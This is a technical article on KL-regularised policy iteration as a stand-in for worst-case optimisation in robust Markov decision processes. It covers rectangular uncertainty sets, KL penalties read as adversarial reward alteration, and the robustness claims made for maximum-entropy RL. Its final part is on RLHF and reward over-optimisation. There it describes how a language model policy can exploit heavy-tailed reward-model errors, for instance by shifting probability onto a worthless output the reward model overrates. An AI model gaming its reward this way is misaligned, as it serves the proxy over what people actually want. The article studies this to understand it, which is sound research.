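# KL-regularised policy iteration as a stand-in for worst-case optimisation: how it works and when its guarantees hold

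## The worst-case problem and the tools for solving it

The goal in a robust decision problem is to find the course of action with the best worst-case performance across several possible environments. The problem arises whenever someone has to plan with a model that may be wrong, as when a warehouse manager relies on two years of sales records or an engineer trains a robot in an imperfect simulator. The planner specifies a set of models consistent with the evidence and prepares for the least favourable one, instead of using only the single best estimate. The mathematical theory dates back to 1973 and has been an active field since the mid-2000s, according to Grand-Clément's (2026) lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*.

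Optimising for the worst case takes a lot of computation. A common way to reduce this is to add a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Depending on where it is added, the penalty can replace the worst case exactly, soften it, or only stabilise the search for a good policy, in which case the worst case must still be computed at every step.

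### Markov decision processes and policy iteration

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving to each next state s′, and a discount factor γ below 1. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. Its return is the expected sum of all rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t.

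Two functions describe how good a policy is. The value function V_π(s) is the expected return from state s onwards. The action-value function Q_π(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following π from then on. Each determines the other:

V_π(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Q_π(s, a)

Q_π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) V_π(s′)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives a rule for updating any guess v at the value function. This rule is the Bellman operator of the policy:

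(T_π v)(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

T_π v is the value of playing π for one step, then stopping and collecting v of the state reached. The optimality version, T, takes the best action in each state instead of averaging over the policy's actions.

Nearly all the later results depend on two properties of these operators. They are monotone, meaning that a higher guess never produces a lower output. They are also contractions, meaning that if two guesses differ by at most d in every state, their outputs differ by at most γd. This is because averaging over next states cannot widen the gap, and discounting then shrinks it. Applying either operator repeatedly therefore converges to a single fixed point from any starting guess. For T_π that point is V_π, and for T it is the best value any policy can reach. With γ = 0.9, 44 repetitions cut the error by a factor of at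 least 100.

Policy iteration alternates between the operators. It starts from some policy π and computes V_π exactly by solving one system of linear equations. It then forms a new policy π′ that picks the action with the highest Q_π(s, a) in each state. It repeats both steps until the policy no longer changes.

The new policy π′ is never worse than the old policy π. Since π′ takes the best action for one step, T_π′ V_π is at least T_π V_π, which equals V_π. T_π′ is monotone, so applying it repeatedly gives a sequence of functions, each at least as high as the one before. T_π′ is also a contraction, so the sequence converges to V_π′. Hence V_π′ ≥ V_π in every state. There are only finitely many policies that pick one action per state, so the procedure ends, and it ends at an optimal policy.

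### The robust problem and its cost

Now suppose that p is uncertain and the planner knows only that it belongs to an uncertainty set P. The robust problem is

max over π of J(π), where J(π) = min over p in P of the expected discounted reward of π under p.

People usually picture the minimisation as the choice of an adversary who sees the policy and picks the model that gives it the lowest expected return. The adversary is a device for stating the guarantee. A policy with J(π) = 5 has an expected return of at least 5 under every model in P, whether or not a real adversary exists.

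Worst-case optimisation takes a lot of computation because each candidate policy has its own worst model. The planner has to solve an inner minimisation to evaluate a policy, and solve it again after changing the policy. In *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026) say they avoid optimising directly because each gradient step on the policy first needs an accurate solution to this inner problem. The problem is also hard because the return multiplies probabilities from successive steps, so it is generally neither concave in the policy nor convex in the model, and the textbook theorems for max-min problems do not apply to it directly.

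How bad this gets depends on the shape of P:

- In a *rectangular* set, the adversary chooses the next-state distribution separately for every state and action.
- In a *state-rectangular* set, the adversary chooses separately for every state, but one choice may fix the distributions of all the actions in that state together.
- In a *linked* set, one choice of model fixes the transitions of several states or actions together.

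The last two overlap because a state-rectangular set can link the actions within a state. It cannot link one state with another, and links between states cause the serious trouble.

When the adversary's choices in different states are not linked, evaluating a policy amounts to solving a second MDP in which the adversary is the decision-maker. The states are the same, the adversary's action in each state is to choose next-state distributions, and its reward is the negative of the planner's. All the tools above still apply. It also makes no difference whether the adversary commits to one model or chooses again at each visit to a state, because an MDP always has an optimal policy that makes the same choice at every visit. If the choices are linked across states, this reduction no longer holds, and evaluating even one fixed policy can be NP-hard.

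However, Lin and colleagues note that rectangularity can make the planner too cautious in large problems, since it lets the worst case occur independently at every state and action.

### A one-step example

A problem with a single decision shows how much the shape of the set matters. The planner takes action A or action B and collects a payoff. Two models are possible.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
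| Action A | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Action B | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The uncertainty is about transitions if each number is read as the probability of reaching a state with reward 1 rather than one with reward 0. A planner who weighted the two models equally would value A at 0.6 and B at 0.55, choose A, and get an expected reward of only 0.2 if model 2 were true.

Suppose first that the adversary chooses a model separately for each action, so that the set is rectangular. It picks model 2 for A and model 1 for B. The worst-case values are then 0.2 for A and 0.3 for B, so the best policy is B. Mixing the actions cannot help, because the worst-case value of any mixture is a weighted average of 0.2 and 0.3.

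Now suppose that one model governs both actions. If the policy plays B with probability q, it earns 1 − 0.7q under model 1 and 0.2 + 0.6q under model 2. The first payoff falls with q and the second rises, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at q = 8/13, or about 0.615. The policy then earns about 0.569 under either model. The guarantee has nearly doubled with the same payoffs because no single model is bad for both actions, so randomising between them raises the worst-case payoff. The set of models links the two actions, but it is still state-rectangular because only one state has any uncertainty.

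### The robust Bellman operator

Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) extended dynamic programming to the robust problem, and the textbook *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) credits Iyengar with the word "rectangularity". The idea is to put the adversary's move inside the one-step update. Write P(s, a) for the next-state distributions on offer at state s and action a. For a rectangular set the robust Bellman operator is

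(T v)(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′) v(s′) ].

For a state-rectangular set, the planner picks a probability for each action and the adversary then picks one joint response for the whole state:

(T v)(s) = max over π(· | s) of min over p in P(s) of Σ_a π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ].

On the one-step example, the first formula gives 0.3 and the second gives 0.569. In the first formula, the adversary's response to each action does not depend on how often the policy plays it. A fully rectangular problem therefore always has a deterministic optimal policy, because the planner can simply choose the action with the highest worst-case value. In the second formula, the adversary's response depends on the mixture of actions, and the optimal probabilities can be irrational. Grand-Clément gives a problem with two states, two actions and rewards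 of 0 and 1 in which the optimal policy plays one action with probability √3 − 1.

Both operators are γ-contractions. For any fixed policy and model, replacing v by w changes the one-step result by at most γ times the largest gap between v and w. Taking minima or maxima over these results preserves that bound.

This proof does not use rectangularity, so the state-by-state operator is also a contraction for linked sets, and applying it repeatedly always converges to a fixed point. That fixed point may not give the best robust return. For closed convex sets, Grand-Clément proves that it does so for every choice of rewards, discount factor and starting distribution exactly when the set is state-rectangular. A contraction theorem alone is therefore not evidence of a worst-case guarantee. Sets that are not state-rectangular need other methods, and *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets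 in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) mentions approximation schemes and algorithms for sets with special structure.

The convexity condition in that theorem matters because without it a policy with memory can beat every memoryless one, though a one-step problem cannot show this. Suppose the planner faces the same choice repeatedly, and one of exactly two models holds throughout. The first outcome then carries information that a policy with memory can use. In Grand-Clément's example, one action is always right and the other always wrong, and which is right depends on the model. The best memoryless policy tosses a coin every time, and his formulas put its worst-case return at 2.37 when γ = 0.9. A policy that tosses the coin once and then sticks to whichever action the outcome showed to be right secures 4.29. This advantage disappears if the adversary may also choose any blend of the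 two models, since under an even blend the first outcome reveals nothing useful. The results in the rest of this survey of methods concern memoryless policies, which can match the worst-case return of policies with memory when the set of models is convex and state-rectangular.

Robust policy iteration computes the worst-case value of the current policy, chooses the policy that attains the maximum in T, and repeats. The argument that the policy never gets worse is the same as before, with the robust operators in place of the ordinary ones. Each round takes more computation, because the robust version has to solve the adversary's MDP and then a max-min problem in every state, whereas ordinary policy iteration solves one linear system.

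### KL divergence and the soft maximum

For two distributions over actions, π and μ, the KL divergence is

KL(π‖μ) = Σ_a π(a) log( π(a) / μ(a) ),

the average under π of log(π/μ). It is infinite if π ever plays an action that μ never plays. Otherwise it is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. Both facts follow from log x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1: put x = μ(a)/π(a) and average under π, and −KL(π‖μ) comes out at no more than zero.

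In a KL-regularised problem, μ is a reference policy, and the planner pays α for each unit of divergence from it. With action values Q(a) in some state, the planner's problem there is to maximise the average value minus the charge. The answer has a closed form, often called the soft maximum:

max over π of { E_π[Q] − α KL(π‖μ) } = α log E_μ exp(Q/α),

and the policy that reaches it plays each action with probability proportional to μ(a) exp(Q(a)/α).

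*Proof.* Let Z = E_μ exp(Q/α) and let π̂(a) = μ(a) exp(Q(a)/α) / Z, which is a probability distribution. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives Q(a) = α log Z + α log( π̂(a)/μ(a) ). Insert this into the objective for an arbitrary π with finite divergence from μ:

E_π[Q] − α KL(π‖μ) = α log Z + α E_π[ log(π̂/μ) − log(π/μ) ] = α log Z − α KL(π‖π̂).

The last term is never positive and vanishes only at π = π̂. ∎

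The proof yields more than the maximum: any other policy falls short of it by exactly α KL(π‖π̂).

In the example, the worst-case values are 0.2 for action A and 0.3 for action B. Suppose the reference policy μ plays each action half the time, which gives an expected value of 0.25, and α = 0.1. Always playing B would raise the expected value by 0.05, but its divergence from μ is log 2, or 0.693, so the penalty of 0.069 would outweigh the gain. The optimal policy plays B with probability 0.731. Its expected value is 0.273 and its penalty is 0.011, so the soft maximum is 0.262. With α = 0.01, the optimal policy almost always plays B and the soft maximum is 0.293. With α = 1, it plays B with probability 0.525 and the soft maximum is 0.251. As α approaches zero, the soft maximum approaches the ordinary maximum over the actions that μ plays, and as α grows very large, it approaches the average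 under μ.

The hedge that secured 0.569 follows from the payoffs of both actions under both models. The soft maximum's randomness has a different source, because it depends only on α and each action's own worst-case value, and these don't contain enough information to justify the hedge. An α of about 0.213 would reproduce the probability 0.615, but only because α happened to be set to that value.

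### Where a KL term can go

The identity removes a maximisation over policies, which simplifies planning but does not by itself protect against an adversary who chooses the transition model. Lin and colleagues therefore keep the minimum over P in every update of their method, Robust Regularized Policy Iteration, and apply the KL term only to the policy. Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, show that penalising the policy amounts to planning against an adversary who alters the rewards, but they stress that it does not protect against altered dynamics. The KL term has different effects when it is applied elsewhere.

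| Where the KL term goes | What it penalises | What happens to the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| On the policy, with a known transition model | Departure of π from μ, at price α | Removed exactly, if it alters rewards; transition errors have no cover |
| On the policy, with the minimum over P kept | Departure of π from μ, at price α | Still in place; the penalty steadies the policy's updates |
| On the transition model | The adversary's departure from the best estimate p0, at price θ | Removed from the computation by a closed formula, but softer: departures from p0 carry a price in place of a fixed limit |
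| Between clean and perturbed behaviour | Change in the policy's action probabilities when its observations are altered | Still in place, inside the penalty: a search for the worst perturbation, or a stand-in for it, remains |

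## A KL penalty on the policy as protection against altered rewards

When the planner knows the transition model, penalising the policy by α per unit of KL divergence gives exactly the same objective as taking the worst case over a set of altered rewards. The planner can therefore maximise the penalised reward without searching for the worst alteration. However, the set of alterations has an unusual shape, so the protection is narrower than it sounds.

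### The equivalence in one state

Take a single state with rewards r(a). An adversary sees the policy and subtracts Δ(a) from the reward of each action, where a negative Δ(a) is an increase. The adversary may use any Δ that satisfies

E_μ exp(Δ/α) ≤ 1.

For every policy π,

E_π[r] − α KL(π‖μ) = min over permitted Δ of E_π[r − Δ].

*Proof.* Put Δ in place of Q in the soft-maximum formula. The formula gives a maximum over policies, so for any particular π

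E_π[Δ] − α KL(π‖μ) ≤ α log E_μ exp(Δ/α) ≤ 0.

No permitted Δ can therefore cost the policy more than α KL(π‖μ). The choice Δ = α log(π/μ) costs exactly that much, and it satisfies the constraint because E_μ[π/μ] adds up the probabilities in π and equals 1. ∎

(If π never plays some action that μ plays, this Δ is minus infinity there, and finite alterations only approach the minimum.)

Let the rewards be r = (1, 0) for actions A and B, with uniform μ and α = 1. The table compares three policies.

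| Probabilities of A and B | Expected reward | KL penalty | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.307 |
| 0.731, 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |

The middle policy is the KL-regularised optimum. Its worst-case reductions are log(0.731/0.5) = 0.380 for A and log(0.269/0.5) = −0.620 for B, so the adversary lowers the higher reward and raises the lower one, making both 0.620.

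The planner is then indifferent between the actions, as in the equilibrium of a two-player game. The probabilities still matter, because they prevent the adversary from pushing the expected reward below 0.620. If the planner played A with probability 0.9, the altered rewards would be 0.412 for A and 1.609 for B, and the worst case would fall to 0.532. Since B's altered reward is higher, the planner should play B more often.

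Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, proved the single-decision equivalence and the indifference property. Their adversary can reduce rewards by any amount but incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with the reductions. (They omit a factor of α from that penalty, which shifts every reduction by the same constant unless α = 1.) They interpret the result as an explanation of random policies, because spreading probability over several actions guards against an adversary who can respond to the policy.

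The adversary cannot lower the average reward under μ. The exponential is convex, so the constraint implies E_μ[Δ] ≤ 0. The adversary therefore cannot lower every reward, or lower one and leave the rest unchanged. In the example, cutting A's reward from 1 to 0.9 with B unchanged gives E_μ exp(Δ) = 1.053, which breaks the constraint. The reward for an action a can fall by at most α log(1/μ(a)), which is 0.693 here.

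Relaxing the constraint to E_μ exp(Δ/α) ≤ exp(ε/α) widens the set of altered rewards. The adversary can then subtract a further ε from every reward, which lowers the worst case of every policy by ε but leaves the best policy unchanged. A planner who fears plain overestimates can therefore keep the KL-regularised policy, but its guaranteed value is lower by ε. Even this weaker guarantee fails if reward errors have heavy enough tails under μ to make E_μ exp(Δ/α) infinite, a problem that also arises in language-model training.

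### Many steps

The extension to a full MDP is short. Let d_π(s) be the expected discounted number of visits to state s under policy π. The return under altered rewards is

Σ_s d_π(s) Σ_a π(a | s) [ r(s, a) − Δ(s, a) ].

The visit counts depend on the policy and the transition model but not on the rewards, so the adversary can minimise in each state separately and the one-state result applies to every term. The expected discounted sum of r − α log(π/μ) is therefore the worst-case return over all Δ that satisfy the constraint in every state. The set of all such Δ is state-rectangular.

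Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, derive this set and carry indifference over to many steps. Let V* be the optimal regularised value and Q* the matching action values. The optimal policy is π*(a | s) = μ(a | s) exp((Q*(s, a) − V*(s))/α), so the worst reduction is

Δ*(s, a) = α log( π*(a | s)/μ(a | s) ) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s),

which is the amount by which action a beats the value of the state. Subtracting it from r leaves the altered reward

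r*(s, a) = V*(s) − γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) V*(s′).

Every policy has the same return under r*, because in the sum of discounted rewards each −γV*(s′) cancels the V*(s′) of the next step, leaving only the value of the starting state. If the choice between rewards 1 and 0 repeats forever with γ = 0.9, V* is 6.20 and both altered rewards are still 0.620.

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove a more general duality that holds for any concave objective defined on how often a policy visits each state and action. This also covers imitation learning and pure exploration. They stress that the regularised optimum is an optimal policy for the adversary's reward, r*. This is a weak result for a KL penalty, because every policy is optimal for r*. The max-min result is stronger, because it shows that no other policy has a better worst case over the same set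 of rewards.

Indifference between actions also depends on the penalty. Under a KL penalty, the regularised policy gives positive probability to every action that μ does, but under some related divergences it may not. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* gives an example with rewards of 1.1 and 0.8 in which the regularised policy always plays the first action, and the altered rewards still differ, at 1.05 and 0.95.

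The same paper includes a grid world with a reward of +5 for reaching a pill and −1 for stepping into water. Brekelmans and colleagues trained policies in it at several penalty weights with γ = 0.99 and plotted the worst-case alteration to the rewards in each state. Next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards it and raises the rewards for moving towards the water. A heavier penalty protects against larger reductions, but the regularised value is lower. With a light penalty, the policy is almost deterministic. They confirmed that the policies were optimal by checking that the altered values were equal across actions in every state.

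Husain and colleagues tested soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm that rewards randomness in the policy, on two simulated control tasks. In the first, swinging up a pendulum, they added a random amount centred on 5 to every reward at or below −5 during training, then measured performance on the true reward over 1,000 episodes. In the second, making a robot run, they added a random amount centred on 3 to every reward at or below 0. In both tasks, some regularisation worked better than none, but performance dropped at a regularisation weight of 1 on the pendulum and 2.5 on the runner.

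These tests do not really check the theorem, because the true rewards were lower than the training rewards wherever the two differed, and the constraint rules out reductions with no offsetting increase. The regularised policies did better on an alteration that the guarantee does not cover, which is encouraging but needs another explanation.

### Reward sets that depend on the policy

In work first published in 2021, Derman and colleagues instead start with a set of rewards and derive the penalty it produces. If the altered rewards in a state form a ball around the nominal ones, the penalty is the radius times the length of the vector of action probabilities. Planning against uncertain rewards then has the same convergence rate as ordinary planning, and the planner can estimate policy gradients from samples of the nominal model alone.

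They also work backwards from familiar penalties to reward sets, using a separate interval for each action. This runs into a difficulty with KL. If the interval for each action is fixed, the adversary always picks its lower end, and the total loss is a weighted sum of fixed amounts, linear in π. The KL divergence is not linear in π. So either one constraint has to link the actions, as in the set above, or the intervals have to move with the policy. Derman and colleagues take the second route. In the notation used here, their set for KL is

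Δ(a) ≤ α log( π(a)/μ(a) ) for every action a.

The worst case is again Δ = α log(π/μ), so the objective is the same, but the guarantee is much weaker. For the policy (0.731, 0.269), every reward in the set raises B's reward by at least 0.620, so the set does not contain the original reward. The original reward is missing for every policy other than μ, because each plays some action less often than μ does. The fixed set, which is the union of these policy-dependent sets over all policies, always contains the original reward.

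A reward set that changes with the policy also undermines comparisons between policies. With a fixed set, a planner can check before training whether the set contains the plausible rewards, and the winning policy has the best worst case over that set. With a changing set, each policy is tested against different rewards, and a policy may score well because its own set is less harmful. Any penalty Ω(π) equals the worst case over a set whose only member is the reward r − Ω(π), so equality with a worst case over a changing set is, by itself, very little evidence of robustness. The KL penalty counts as robust because a fixed set gives the same value.

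Recent work has turned to which rewards belong in the set at all. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, start from the fact that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, for any function Φ of the state, leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Standard uncertainty sets contain many rewards that differ only in this way. An adversary trained on noisy samples can drift among them without finding a worse case. (The reward r* above is an extreme instance: averaged over next states, it consists of nothing but such a term.)

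One method replaces each family of equivalent rewards with a single representative. Projecting every reward the adversary considers onto its representative would be slow, so the method projects only the base reward and then solves an ordinary regularised problem. This gives a lower bound on the robust objective in general and its exact value for entropy and KL sets. In the reported experiments, the method had higher returns than robust baselines in every environment tested, and smaller losses when the rewards were perturbed.

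The projection can change which policy has the best worst case. Suppose two actions lead to the same state and each has a reward anywhere between 0 and 1. Every policy then has a worst case of 0. One projection that Liu and colleagues illustrate subtracts the second reward from both. The worst case becomes minus the probability of the first action, which favours the second action for no good reason. Their theorem avoids this by adding a common starting state whose reward can absorb the shift, so that returns stay unchanged. An implementation must follow this convention for the equality to hold.

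### Is maximum-entropy training robust to its own reward?

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds α H(π) to the reward, where H(π) = −Σ_a π(a) log π(a) is the entropy of the policy. With a uniform μ over |A| actions,

α H(π) = α log |A| − α KL(π‖μ).

The two objectives differ by a constant, so they produce the same policy. But the constant changes the reward set, and this has caused a disagreement.

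Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that for α = 1 the maximum-entropy objective equals a worst case over rewards. The allowed rewards are those for which the sum of log Σ_a exp(Δ(s, a)) along a trajectory, averaged over the policy's trajectories, is at most ε. This set depends on the policy too, because the average is over the states the policy visits. The paper states the equality for some positive ε. By the argument in the first part of this section, the equality is exact at ε = 0, and a positive ε lowers every policy's worst case by ε.

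They also write that maximum-entropy training is "not robust with respect to the reward function it is trained on", and in an appendix they argue that more entropy may make a policy less robust. In the example, the policy (0.731, 0.269) has entropy 0.582, so its maximum-entropy objective is 1.313. The policy earns only 0.731 under the training reward, so the objective cannot be a guarantee for that reward. This happens because the state-by-state constraint for maximum-entropy training is Σ_a exp(Δ(a)/α) ≤ 1. With unchanged rewards, the left-hand side is |A|, which exceeds 1 whenever there is more than one action, so the adversary has to raise rewards to satisfy the constraint.

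Brekelmans and colleagues attribute the problem to the missing reference policy, μ. When the constraint includes μ, the constrained quantity is exactly 1 for unaltered rewards, so the training reward belongs to the set. Including μ also reverses the effect of α. The entropy constraint is equivalent to requiring that the maximum over π of E_π[Δ] + α H(π) be at most zero. A larger α raises that maximum and shrinks the set. With KL, the quantity maximised is E_π[Δ] − α KL(π‖μ). Its maximum falls as α grows, so the set expands.

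Brekelmans and colleagues give the better description for altered rewards. The trained policy is the same under both descriptions, but theirs guarantees 0.620 over a set that includes the training reward, while the entropy version guarantees 1.313 over a set that excludes it. Their correction does not settle the matter for altered dynamics, which Eysenbach and Levine were discussing in the quoted remark.

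### Altered dynamics and a different reward

For dynamics, Eysenbach and Levine obtain only a lower bound, and only if training uses a different reward. They assume positive rewards and episodes of T steps, and define the pessimistic reward

r̄ = (1/T) log r(s, a) + H[s′ | s, a],

where the last term is the entropy of the next state. If J_ME(π; p, r) is the maximum-entropy objective of π under model p and reward r, their bound is

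min over p̃ of J_ME(π; p̃, r) ≥ exp( J_ME(π; p, r̄) + log T ).

The logarithm appears because changing the dynamics multiplies a trajectory's probability by the ratios p̃/p. Taking logs turns these factors into a sum, and each log(p̃/p) acts like an altered reward, to which the reward theorem applies. Moving the logarithm inside averages loosens the bound at each step, which is one reason the result is an inequality. Computing the entropy term in r̄ also requires knowing the dynamics, unless they are equally random everywhere, which makes the term constant.

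The set of models also normally leaves out the training dynamics, much as the entropy version of the reward set leaves out the training reward. The set limits the penalty on an altered model p̃, which is log Σ p/p̃ at each step, with the sum running over all actions and next states. When every next state is possible, even the unaltered model has a penalty of log(|A||S|) per step, where |S| is the number of states. The limit in Eysenbach and Levine's formula is the entropy of the policy plus that of the altered dynamics, which reaches log(|A||S|) only if both are uniformly random. They note that their set differs from the standard KL-constrained sets, and that maximum-entropy training may not be robust over those.

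Their experiments are more favourable than the theorem. In most of them they compared maximum-entropy training with a standard algorithm that learns a deterministic policy:

- **Changed masses.** On an existing benchmark for robust methods, they averaged 30 evaluation episodes and repeated training with 5 random seeds. Maximum-entropy training with a large entropy weight was at least competitive with two purpose-built robust methods.
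- **A moved puck.** They displaced a puck 20 steps into an episode of a pushing task. Every entropy weight worked without the disturbance, but only the largest coped with big displacements.
- **A moved hole.** In a peg-insertion task, they searched for the worst position of the hole. Both methods succeeded almost 100% of the time for small shifts. At 1.5 and 2 cm only the maximum-entropy policy still solved the task, and beyond that neither did.
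- **A new obstacle.** In a navigation task, the maximum-entropy policy often got around an obstacle that the deterministic policy always hit. Adding noise to the deterministic policy also got it around, but sent it into costly areas.

The random policies were probably robust because they had learned several routes, some of which still worked after the change. The hole experiment is the closest to a worst-case test because it involved a search for the most harmful shift. None of these experiments establishes the theorem's guarantee, which concerns a different reward and a different set of models.

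A further test, of reward robustness on four simulated control tasks, is close to circular. It scores each policy π on its worst-case reward, r − log π, whose average under π is E_π[r] + H(π). Maximum-entropy training maximises this same objective, so its success on this test shows that the optimiser works but adds little evidence of robustness.

### Why uncertain transitions fall outside

The proof for many steps relied on visit counts that the adversary could not change. An adversary who alters transitions changes them, along with the value of each action. For a fixed guess v at the value function, replacing p with p̃ has the same one-step effect as the reward reduction

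Δ(s, a) = γ Σ_s′ [ p(s′ | s, a) − p̃(s′ | s, a) ] v(s′).

Even a large α may not cover this reduction, because a harmful change of dynamics can make every action worse. That lowers the average under μ, which the KL constraint never allows.

The two-model example from the previous section illustrates the failure. Suppose the planner trusts model 1, where A returns 1.0 and B returns 0.3, and uses a uniform μ with α = 1. The regularised policy plays A with probability 0.668 and has a regularised value of 0.710. If model 2 is true, A returns 0.2 and B returns 0.8, so the policy's expected return is only 0.399. Increasing α cannot bring model 2 into the protected set, because model 2 lowers the average return under μ from 0.65 to 0.5. As α grows, the policy approaches uniform, and its regularised value approaches 0.65. Its true value under model 2 approaches 0.5, still below the 0.569 that the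 hedge guarantees. Derman and colleagues show that a regulariser must depend on the value function as well as the policy to recover robustness to transitions.

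## KL penalties and flawed reward models in language-model training

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model r̂ learns to give the preferred response the higher score. The developers then train the language model π to maximise

E_π[r̂] − α KL(π‖μ),

where μ is the language model at the start of this stage. In the terms used so far, a prompt is a state, a whole response is an action, and each problem lasts one step.

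The learned reward r̂ only approximates the true reward r, meaning what people actually want. Let Δ = r̂ − r be the amount by which r̂ overrates a response. By the equivalence between KL penalties and altered rewards, every policy satisfies

E_π[r] ≥ E_π[r̂] − α KL(π‖μ) − α log E_μ exp(Δ/α).

The last term does not depend on the policy, so maximising the penalised score also maximises a lower bound on the true reward. This bound exists only if E_μ exp(Δ/α) is finite.

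### Heavy-tailed errors

An error Δ is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that e^{tx} P_μ(Δ > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every t > 0. Since E_μ exp(tΔ) is at least e^{tx} P_μ(Δ > x) for every x, the exponential moment is infinite for every α, so no penalty weight, however large, gives a floor.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, construct policies that exploit this. Suppose the scores r̂ are heavy-tailed under μ. Pick a high score t and raise the total probability of responses scoring above t to c/t, keeping the relative probabilities on each side of t unchanged. The average score rises by roughly c or more, because a share c/t of the responses now scores above t. The KL cost is about

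(c/t) log( (c/t) / P_μ(r̂ > t) ).

If r̂ is heavy-tailed under μ, −log P_μ(r̂ > t) eventually falls below any fixed positive multiple of t, so the required KL divergence tends to zero as t grows. A policy can therefore reach any average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from μ. If the true reward is light-tailed under μ (its tail shrinks at least exponentially fast), it cannot rise with the score, because its average is at most μ's average in the limit as the divergence goes to zero. The name refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

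For example, suppose μ gives some worthless output one chance in a billion, and the reward model scores it at 1,000 when ordinary responses score around 0. Moving 1% of the probability onto that output costs

0.01 log(0.01/10⁻⁹) + 0.99 log 0.99 ≈ 0.15 nats

and adds 10 to the average score. With α = 1, the optimal policy goes much further and produces the output almost every time, since a score of 1,000 far outweighs a penalty of 20.7.

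A single bad output does not make a distribution heavy-tailed, so a large enough α would still work here. But α must be about 48 to keep E_μ exp(Δ/α) down to about 2. If ordinary scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a penalty that large limits the gain from training on them to about 0.02.

The theorem shows that these low-KL policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the divergence are more likely to both grow large, in which case the true reward may grow too.

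They also looked for heavy tails in two reward models of the time, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores on random text and on a chatbot's own responses mostly looked close to normal, although the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that the larger model overrated. Giving the best sequence they found 1% of the probability would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only 0.026. That is reassuring about those models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible text and is weak evidence about the reward models of 2026.

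### Light-tailed errors and over-optimisation

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper bound, then the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as α falls. This follows from the closed form of the optimal policy, which multiplies the probability of each response under μ by exp(r̂/α) = exp(r/α) exp(Δ/α), up to normalisation. If r and Δ are independent under μ, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of r. As long as the exponential moments are finite, the policy therefore has the same expected true reward as one trained on r itself with the same α.

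Real errors are probably not independent of quality. In one of their examples, the true reward is standard normal and the error averages zero at every level of quality. However, responses with true reward between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have none. The highest scores then come from mediocre responses with lucky errors. As selection becomes stricter, the average true reward approaches 1 and stops there. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among the mediocre responses the best ones need the least luck.)

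A weaker guarantee survives dependence. Suppose the scores and the errors are each normally distributed under μ, with standard deviations σ_r̂ and σ_Δ. The optimal policy at divergence K raises the average score by σ_r̂ √(2K). The floor above, with the most favourable α, limits the rise in the average error to σ_Δ √(2K). The true reward therefore rises by at least

(σ_r̂ − σ_Δ) √(2K).

If the score has a standard deviation of 1 and its error has one of 0.6, then at a divergence of 8 nats the score rises by 4 and the true reward by at least 1.6. This is the best case for a KL penalty, because the errors have thin tails and are smaller than the differences the reward model detects.

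Experiments show that training can leave this regime. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a fixed "gold" reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller proxy models on its preference labels. The gold reward rose roughly with √K, then levelled off or fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern called reward over-optimisation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between errors and quality explains it, because the reward models they tested looked light-tailed.

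Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data to this picture. In their model, the true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the data contain M comparisons, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. The gain in true reward is then at most

σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

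The limit in K follows from applying the exponential-moment argument to the true reward instead of the error. The limit in M holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, about 2pM of them relevant, and the policy cannot do better than pick the best of those. Raising the divergence budget much above log(pM) therefore adds risk without increasing the achievable gain. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the useful budget by only about 2.3 nats.

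The tests of the dependence on M used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold reward followed √(log M) closely (R² = 0.992), but log M fitted almost as well (0.990). Growth with √M fitted much worse (0.803). For the larger proxies, √(log M) was more clearly the best fit. The policies in these tests came from picking the highest-scoring of N samples or reweighting samples by exp(r̂/α). Neither method involves reinforcement learning, so the tests don't capture any effects of that training process.

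### Chi-squared penalties

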